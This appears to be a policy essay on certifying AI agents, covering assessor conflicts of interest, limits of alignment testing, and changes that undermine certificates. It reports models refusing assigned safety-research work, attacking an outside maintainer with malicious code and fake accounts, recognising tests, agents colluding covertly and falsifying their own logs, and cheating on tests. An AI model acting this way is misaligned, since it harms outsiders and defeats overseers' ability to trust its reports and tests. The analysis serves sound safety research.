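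None of these studies compares outside review with no outside review. An outsider assessed nearly all the devices in Hwang and colleagues' sample, so the study tests whether a public agency with a demanding standard does better than private bodies with a looser one. It gives some support to the case for government testing of the most dangerous AI models, but it provides very little evidence about whether a hiring agent needs an assessor at all.

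Researchers may soon be able to study that question in the EU. If the revision passes, makers of reusable surgical instruments will no longer need a notified body. Researchers could then compare incidents involving these instruments, before and after the change, with incidents involving similar devices that still need one.

### Agreeing on the risk

Grading devices by risk works fairly well because most of the criteria are physical facts, such as how long a device stays in the body. Even so, the EU had to move breast implants up a class in 2003, and it has struggled to classify software, which doesn't touch the body. The 2017 regulation put most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions, into classes that require review by a notified body. The Commission now wants to move some of it back to a lower class.

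AI agents are more like the apps than the heart valves. Stein and colleagues could give only a very wide range of risk ratings even for advanced AI as a whole. The danger of an agent product also depends on what the deployer connects it to. A heart valve is in class III in every hospital. An AI travel agent that can only look up train times would be in the lowest class on any reasonable scale, but the same software with access to passports and a payment card would not.

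## Can an assessor be trusted when the developer pays?

PIP chose and paid the company that certified its breast implants, and the FRONTIER Act would let AI developers choose and pay their assessors too. Such an assessor can lose a client by writing an unfavourable report. Whether that should worry anyone else depends on what the assessor would lose by writing a false report.

### When honesty pays

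Suppose an assessor cares only about money and has found a serious fault in a client's model. It has a reason to report the fault if

*p × L > F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report. *L* is what the assessor would then lose, including fines, damages and other clients. *F* is the future income, after costs, that it would lose by telling the truth. The numbers below are invented:

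| Term | Value | Honesty would pay if this term alone were |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of exposure | 10% | above 25% |
| *L*, loss if exposed | $12 million | above $30 million |
| *F*, future fees from this client | $3 million ($1 million a year for three years) | below $1.2 million |

The expected penalty is 10% of $12 million, or $1.2 million. The fees are worth $3 million, so the assessor would gain financially by hiding the fault. Large penalties do little to deter this when hardly anyone can detect a false report. If *p* were 0.1%, *L* would have to exceed $3 billion.

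Auditors have traditionally argued that their reputation keeps them honest, because a firm with many clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, reviews the reasons reputation can fail to do this. Outsiders may be unable to recognize a bad audit, one client may be worth more to the firm than its reputation, and some firms may attract business by being known as accommodating.

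*F* can include more than audit fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to shares in the developer and the hope of a job there. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories said a report could cost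 as little as $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half in a new system with four features:

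- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
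- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of factories were below the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Many of the invented readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

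The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

Psychologists have suggested that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. But 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently could measure pollution when they had a reason to.

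In the inequality, random assignment and central payment brought *F* close to zero, back-checks raised *p*, and accuracy pay added to *L*. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They expect the parts to depend on each other. For example, without back-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

The old system limited how long an auditor could stay and had a severe penalty on paper, but a large share of the reports were still false.

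Auditing frontier AI differs in important ways from auditing the Gujarat factories. A second team could check an auditor's reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney, but no such instrument exists for alignment. The regulator also enforced its rules, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these factories in the year before the study. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more than 30 audit firms, so no auditor had to keep any one client. The experiment is a better guide to auditing AI travel agents, because there are many of them and some of their promised behavior is easy to check, such as keeping to a spending limit.

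### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. One reason was that investors could photocopy a rating someone else had paid for. (An AI assessor funded by hospitals would have the same trouble, since each hospital would prefer to read a report that another had bought.)

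Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, argues that the root cause of the inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–08 was that issuers paid the agencies. The agencies had insisted that committees and fixed fees protected their judgement. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, agreed that issuers' influence caused no significant conflicts. Five years later its staff found that some agencies had let key people in the rating process join fee discussions.

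The inflated ratings do not prove that the fees were to blame, because the agencies also misjudged the housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give stronger evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if *F* mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team.

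This evidence fits AI better than the evidence from Gujarat in one respect, because ratings also involve judgement and a few large firms. Three agencies issued about 95% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019. But borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare thousands of ratings with what happened. Assessors of frontier models have almost no such record. If rating agencies could inflate their ratings for years despite having one, an AI assessor could probably do so for longer.

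### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. At Boeing, these employees were accountable to the FAA for their findings, but Boeing paid their salaries.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Bad readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that delegating FAA certification work to Boeing employees created inherent conflicts of interest. It also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did this work. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and about 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

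For these employees, *F* was their career, which is hard to outweigh. It is less clear that their conflict of interest caused the crashes. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the FAA's own engineers. An independent reviewer with the same incomplete information might also have approved the software.

The Boeing case is mainly relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that a developer's staff could do some third-party work if they were separate enough from the original team. It is less relevant to outside auditors, who can at least have more than one client.

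### What today's AI evaluators stand to lose

METR, the best-known evaluator of frontier models, does not charge for its assessments. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has an auditing institute, AVERI, that also refuses money from developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

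Both organizations do accept free use of the developers' models, which can be worth a lot. Permission to see an unreleased model or a company's internal records is worth more, because no donor can buy it. The developer grants this access and can withdraw it, so *F* for these evaluators consists mostly of access.

METR could not easily replace a developer that stopped working with it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and nine of those included an OpenAI model. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

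Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the staff were checking for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

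METR also acknowledges, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that its need for good relations affected a larger exercise with several companies. It designed the exercise so that companies could leave quietly, and it was slower to contest their redactions.

METR nevertheless often publishes unflattering findings. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In October, it reported new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. An evaluator can evidently publish bad news on these terms, but readers cannot know what it left out.

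Donations create a different conflict of interest. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that many evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for more evaluations, and that dramatic findings attract attention. This would tempt an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, which doesn't reliably offset the pressure to play it down that comes from depending on a developer.

Ordinary fees will matter more as the companies that signed the White House accord hire auditors. Desai notes that the accord has no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then assess those same controls as an independent auditor.

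### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on employees who can explain what the evaluator is looking at. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and two METR staff and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains.

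On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company, and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that they followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outsiders as they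 used to.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company needs rules about confidential material, and an employee can break them while doing useful work. But the effect on other staff may not depend on who is right. If employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the careful ones will say less. That lowers the chance that anyone discovers a false claim by the company, even if the evaluator is independently funded. OpenAI could reduce the damage by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what OpenAI's staff may discuss.

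### Which remedy changes which term

| Remedy | Term it changes | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Lowers *F* | Developers still control access |
| Random or government assignment | Lowers *F* | Few qualified assessors to assign |
| Rotation | Lowers *F* | The assessor may hope to come back |
| Back-checks | Raise *p* | Many findings are judgements, not measurements |
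| Liability | Raises *L* | Courts have no settled standard to apply |
| Supervision of auditors | Raises *p* and *L* | The supervisor needs scarce experts |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This would help with commercial auditors, but much less with METR, which already gets its funding elsewhere and needs the developers' permission for access. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce METR's *F* far more.

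After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to set up a system for assigning credit rating agencies to complex securities. The SEC never did. Bush still favours random selection but, given the SEC's reluctance, recommends European rules that limit how long an issuer can keep one agency and sometimes require two ratings. If a government assigned assessors to AI developers, politicians would also have some influence over which assessor examines which developer.

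**Rotation.** In the invented example, an assessor with only one year left would have $1 million at stake instead of $3 million, and would make more money by being honest. Gujarat's three-year limit achieved little because hardly anyone checked the reports. Because there are only a few developers, an assessor that leaves one will soon want work from another, and a reputation for leniency might help it get the job.

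A second team could back-check an auditor by rerunning a random sample of its tests without warning. This would catch an auditor who invented the result of a hacking test, but two teams could disagree about whether a model's alignment risk is "low" or "very low" without either having lied. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A government tester could train a model with a known fault and give it to an auditor among the ordinary versions.

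Some legal scholars want financial auditors and rating agencies to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. Langenbucher argues that strict liability would suit AI assessors badly and prefers accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. That seems right while there is so little agreement on what a competent AI assessment includes. But the near-total immunity in the FRONTIER Act goes too far the other way because it keeps *L* low. Mandatory insurance would raise it.

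**Supervision.** After Enron, Congress created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. A similar body for AI could run the back-checks and punish assessors who fail them. It could also require assessors to submit the drafts they wrote before the developer's review.

For frontier models, a right of access and some form of back-check should come first. The developer can still punish an assessor for being honest if access isn't guaranteed, and even a heavy penalty for dishonesty is unlikely to be imposed if nobody checks the assessor's work.

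### Evidence that would decide among them

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI agents and separate the parts that Duflo and colleagues had to test together. If 200 suppliers of travel and shopping agents took part, half would choose and pay their own assessors, and a fund would assign and pay assessors for the other half. A second laboratory would retest 50 randomly chosen agents from each half. All the assessors would check the same measurable promises, such as staying within a spending limit and asking before sharing a passport number. At the end, a separate team would test every agent to find out which passes were false.

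If retesting alone removed most of the false passes, suppliers could keep choosing their own assessors, which would be simpler and cheaper. If false passes remained common until a fund began choosing the assessors, the case for pooling payments and assigning assessors would be much stronger.

There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, but several assessors could examine the same model, as the two rating agencies rated the same companies. If assessors paid by the developer were consistently milder than those paid by donors or governments, especially when they had more business to lose, that would be good evidence that *F* distorts their judgement. A supervisor with access to the drafts could also count how often a developer's review removed an unfavourable conclusion.

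Testing assessors on models with planted faults would help separate dishonesty from lack of skill. If assessors missed the faults just as often when a fund paid them as when the developer did, changing who pays would not fix the problem, and the money would be better spent on improving the tests.

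## Can anyone test an agent's alignment well enough to certify it?

An assessor's independence is of little use if its tests miss the faults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and considers testing whether a model will misbehave significantly harder than testing what it can do.

### How testers look for misalignment

In a staged scenario, the tester invents a situation in which the model could misbehave and watches what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models jobs as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do some of the work. A hospital stages a small scenario when it poses as a hotel to find out whether its travel agent gives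 away a surgeon's address.

An automated audit runs many such scenarios with little human labour. One AI model plays the user, the websites and the tools while the model under test tries to do its job. A model then classifies what happened. AISI uses its own version of Petri, an open-source program for running these audits. The results depend heavily on the scenarios. Anthropic cautions that one model may seem to misbehave less than another partly because the testers never found the scenario most likely to bring out its fault.

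Interpretability tools let a tester examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers, for example to look for signs that the model has recognized a test without mentioning it. This requires access to the model itself, which usually only the developer has.

The remaining method is to search records of what agents have already done. Nothing has to be staged, but there can be far too many records for people to read. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, including one or more that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering files that METR, an outside organization,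 had requested. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which no outsider could have obtained. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scenario | A working copy of the model or agent, ideally with its full written reasoning | Developer, integrator, deployer or outside assessor |
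| Automated audit | The same, with permission to make thousands of runs | Developer, or an assessor with generous access |
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity | Developer, or an assessor it lets in |
| Search of past use | Logs and transcripts | Deployer for its own agent, developer for its own service |

An outside evaluator typically gets enough access for the first method and a little of the second. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. It was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment, but an alignment tester with the same access could not have looked inside the model or searched records of its past use.

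### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an AI travel agent sends a passport scan to the wrong recipient in a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it completes *n* independent test tasks without doing so is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the tester sees no leaks, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies *(1 − p)ⁿ* = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this value is about 3/*n*.

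After 3,000 clean trials, the agent could still leak one scan in every 1,000 tasks. If it handles 100,000 tasks a day for all its customers, that is up to 100 leaks a day. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 clean trials cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would take 300,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one a year would take about 110 million. A single leak during the original 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

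Whether a limit of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the fault. Most hospitals would accept it for booking the wrong seat, but none should accept it for mishandling passport scans.

Real tests also rarely provide independent trials. In an automated audit that AISI published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which gives an upper limit of 1% on how often it would try. But these were 100 scenarios repeated three times, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. Counting each scenario as one trial raises the limit to 3%. The whole audit took about 3,300 runs across eight models, so 3,000 independent trials of one model would be an unusually large test.

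The limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Three thousand domestic flight bookings without a problem would provide very little evidence about how an agent handles visas.

### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. An agent might leak 1% of its real customers' scans but recognize every test and behave perfectly in it. It would pass 3,000 trials or 3 million, and then leak 1,000 scans a day. More trials would only give a more precise measure of how the agent behaves in tests.

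An alignment test could overstate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it may then do things it would not do to real people. But a model that thinks someone is checking its alignment may behave better than usual, so the test could understate the danger.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for two suspicions in the written reasoning of the eight models in AISI's audit: that their tool results were fabricated, and that they were in an alignment test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified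 a test of alignment. Newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often, both while working and when asked.

A model can also suspect a test without writing anything down. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each one from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher meant that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the share of transcripts with such a score was:

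| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If a tester discarded 43% of 3,000 clean trials, 1,710 would remain, and the upper limit would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570. That would be tolerable if the tools caught every case, but nobody knows how many they miss. The scenarios that matter most may also be the ones that make a model suspicious, because a chance to commit a serious crime unobserved looks like a test.

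The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. If a model notices a test but acts as it would have anyway, its awareness doesn't distort the results. Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way in the document describing the character it wants Claude to have, but that doesn't show that Claude does so.

Models can also suspect a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's own internal traffic. At that rate, an agent with 100,000 real tasks a day would mistake 760 of them for simulations, and might treat real customers as simulated.

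### Two accounts of one attack

In July 2026 a model did exactly that to a real programmer, and two organizations investigated the incident separately. AISI had been testing whether AI models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. During one test, Mythos 5 abandoned the permitted methods and chose a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

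This was the worst of several cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with various models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out on the same day in October as AISI's alignment report.

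#### What each could see

A few researchers at each organization could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI had built the test and could rerun it. It also had the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models for comparison, which Anthropic would not normally get from a competitor. But AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so it could only offer hypotheses about why the model behaved as it did, and Anthropic was in a better position to test those hypotheses.

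Anthropic and AISI both had a stake in the matter. Anthropic had a product to defend, and AISI had connected the model to the internet and conceded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of AISI's challenges also contained mistakes, such as instructions that prohibited the only intended route to the solution. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for another review, which seems wise.

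#### What AISI found

AISI's researchers replayed the attack with simulated tools. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

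Yet after about four of the edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would hurt a real person. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, some much less often. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

This result shows that interviewing an agent about right and wrong, the simplest kind of alignment test, is not enough to certify it. An assessor who used only this test on Mythos 5 would have been satisfied with its answers.

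Mythos 5 also justified itself with bad arguments. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was invented, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date being 2026, though the year really was 2026. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training may have rewarded it, because a model that finds reasons to disregard obstacles completes more tasks.

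AISI then put eight models through its automated audit, with 100 new scenarios, to see how common such attacks were:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
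| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but a certifier should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry it out.

#### Where they agreed and differed

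Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did much less of this. Anthropic did not play down the outside organization's factual findings. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and rated it about as serious as an earlier case in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better results. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models were also much better at recognizing alignment tests, so the improvement might disappear outside such tests. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

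Two competent teams read the same transcripts and agreed about the model that had misbehaved, but could not establish whether its successors were safer. This is awkward for certification because a buyer would want a certificate for the successors.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's August inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows what an outsider can learn once something has gone wrong. OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them use its models at unusually high volume to analyse the data. In six days, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which supplied one of the investigators, established a good deal:

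- The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.
- The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, which OpenAI had set by mistake.
- Their main aim in attacking Hugging Face was apparently to learn how OpenAI's software would score them. Stealing the answers mattered less.
- Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that it was out of scope and unethical, but wanted to help the others.
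- In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

The last finding suggests that certifying agents from their logs is risky. The agents tried to fool the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people, but an auditor relies on the same records as the scorer. Investigators could detect the changes partly because the agents had not tried to hide their reasoning.

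Testing the agents one at a time would also have missed much of this behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together the agents achieved things that probably no single agent could have. A certificate for one travel agent would not cover how a thousand copies behave when they can talk to one another.

The inquiry needed OpenAI's agreement to give the investigators access, and it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication and did not check its claims. Still, the investigators had real behaviour to work from, and finding out what happened is much easier than predicting what a model will do next year.

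### Is certification premature?

Given such results, a cautious reader may conclude that alignment testing is too new a science to support certificates yet. Assessors still lack an agreed limit and a track record, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

A stronger objection is that certificates would do harm in the meantime. A hospital that would otherwise have watched its AI travel agent closely might stop reading the approval requests once the agent was certified. Regulators might assume that someone else was dealing with the problem. The certificate for PIP breast implants reassured women who would have been better off with doubts.

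Mythos 5 provides some support for this view. Before its release, Anthropic judged in the system card that the model's behaviour in tests was "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later audit, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI designed its scenarios around a fault it already knew about, and Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most of its runs, which may have lowered its rate. But anyone who had certified Mythos 5 in June based on the earlier comparison would have had to justify that decision in August.

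Supporters of auditing answer that an auditor doesn't need to certify that a model is safe and can instead attest to something narrower, for instance that a developer ran 3,000 staged bookings on the version it sells, published every result and saw no leaks. An auditor can also check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026) did this in the spring for Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It read an unredacted copy and reviewed the report again after Anthropic revised it.

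Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did the same for part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot tell if its evidence is wrong.

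The reply is partly right. Narrow statements can be checked, they make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, and an honest one would have exposed PIP. But they protect people from a developer's dishonesty and carelessness more than from its ignorance. Anthropic may well have run every test on Mythos 5 properly and reported each one accurately, in which case a process audit a few weeks before the attack would have found nothing wrong. Buyers will also tend to read "audited" as "safe", however carefully the auditor words the statement.

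Today's tests give better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. A model may pass only because it recognized the test or because the tester chose the wrong scenarios. An attack on a stranger has fewer innocent explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this in a case involving a real person.

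### What would change the answer

The most direct advance would be a way to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Testers would run the same scenario twice, changing only whether the model believes it is a test, and compare the results. If interpretability tools could reliably switch that belief off, and newer models then behaved as well as they do now, AISI and Anthropic could settle their disagreement, and trials without misbehaviour would begin to count as evidence of alignment.

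Deliberately hiding faults in models would show how often assessors' tests miss them. If assessors found all of 300 hidden faults, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate below 1%, at least for faults of that kind. Faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

A record of successful predictions would persuade more people than either. Before an agent went on sale, an assessor would publish an estimate, such as two to five privacy leaks per million tasks, which could later be compared with deployers' logs. Nobody would need to understand how a model works internally to make that comparison, and after a few dozen products, buyers would know whose estimates to trust. Certificates for AI agents that book travel could become credible this way within a few years, since leaks and wrong tickets are frequent enough to count.

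Counting failures or insurance claims gives no warning of a fault that appears once and does enormous damage, or of a model that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity to misbehave. To certify a frontier model against these dangers, an assessor would need to infer the model's intentions from its internal activity, using a method already shown to be accurate on other models.

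## Does a certificate survive changes to the model and its use?

A laboratory that has tested one kettle can vouch for the next hundred thousand because so little changes between them. The factory works from the same drawings, inspectors come back to check that it does, and a kettle's design doesn't change with use. The maker can still depart from the tested prototype, as the maker of the certified steam iron did by altering it during production.

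Software should have an advantage over products like kettles, which vary slightly from one to the next, because every copy of an AI travel agent starts out identical. But the copies match what the assessor tested only until someone updates them, and several companies can each do that without telling the others.

### Who changes an agent and who notices

| Change | Who makes it | Who would probably notice |
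|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developer | The integrator, if the developer announces it |
| New tool | Integrator | The deployer, if it reads the release notes |
| New permission | Deployer | Only the deployer |
| New instructions | Integrator or deployer | Whoever wrote them |
| Memory gathered in use | The agent, from its tasks | Perhaps nobody |
| Contact with other agents | Whoever connects them, including outsiders | Perhaps nobody, until something goes wrong |
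| New purpose | The deployer's staff | Their manager, perhaps |

Changes to an agent's memory are especially hard to track. Suppose a surgeon approves all the travel agent's requests within seconds. The agent might store a note that this surgeon dislikes interruptions, and stop asking for approval. The assessor tested the agent with an empty memory, and nobody at the hospital decided to change anything.

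A certified system can also get worse when someone improves another system it relies on. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's supplier updates it with newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may miss patients it would have caught before.

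### Small changes with large effects

A little further training can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks, so an assessor can't assume that small changes have small effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

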